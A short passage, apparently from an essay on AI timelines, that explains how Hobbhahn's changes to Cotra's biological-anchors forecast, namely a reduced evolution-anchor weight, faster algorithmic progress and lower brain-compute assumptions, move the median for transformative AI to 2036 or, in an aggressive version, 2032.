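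Hobbhahn's cut mainly reduces the chance that transformative AI arrives very late, and has little effect on the middle of the forecast. If the 7 percentage points go to the other five hypotheses in proportion to Cotra's weights, the average gain over evolution rises from about 6.4 orders of magnitude to 7.0. At the growth rate Cotra expected, that brings the forecast date forward by about a year.

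Hobbhahn's median is nevertheless 2036, about 16 years earlier than Cotra's, mostly because of his other changes. He assumed that the computing requirement halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, instead of every 2 to 3.5. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, while Cotra assumed ten times as much. Because the neural-network anchors grow with the square of model size, this change alone lowers them by about 3 orders of magnitude. His more aggressive version keeps the same 3% weight on evolution and has a median of about 2032.
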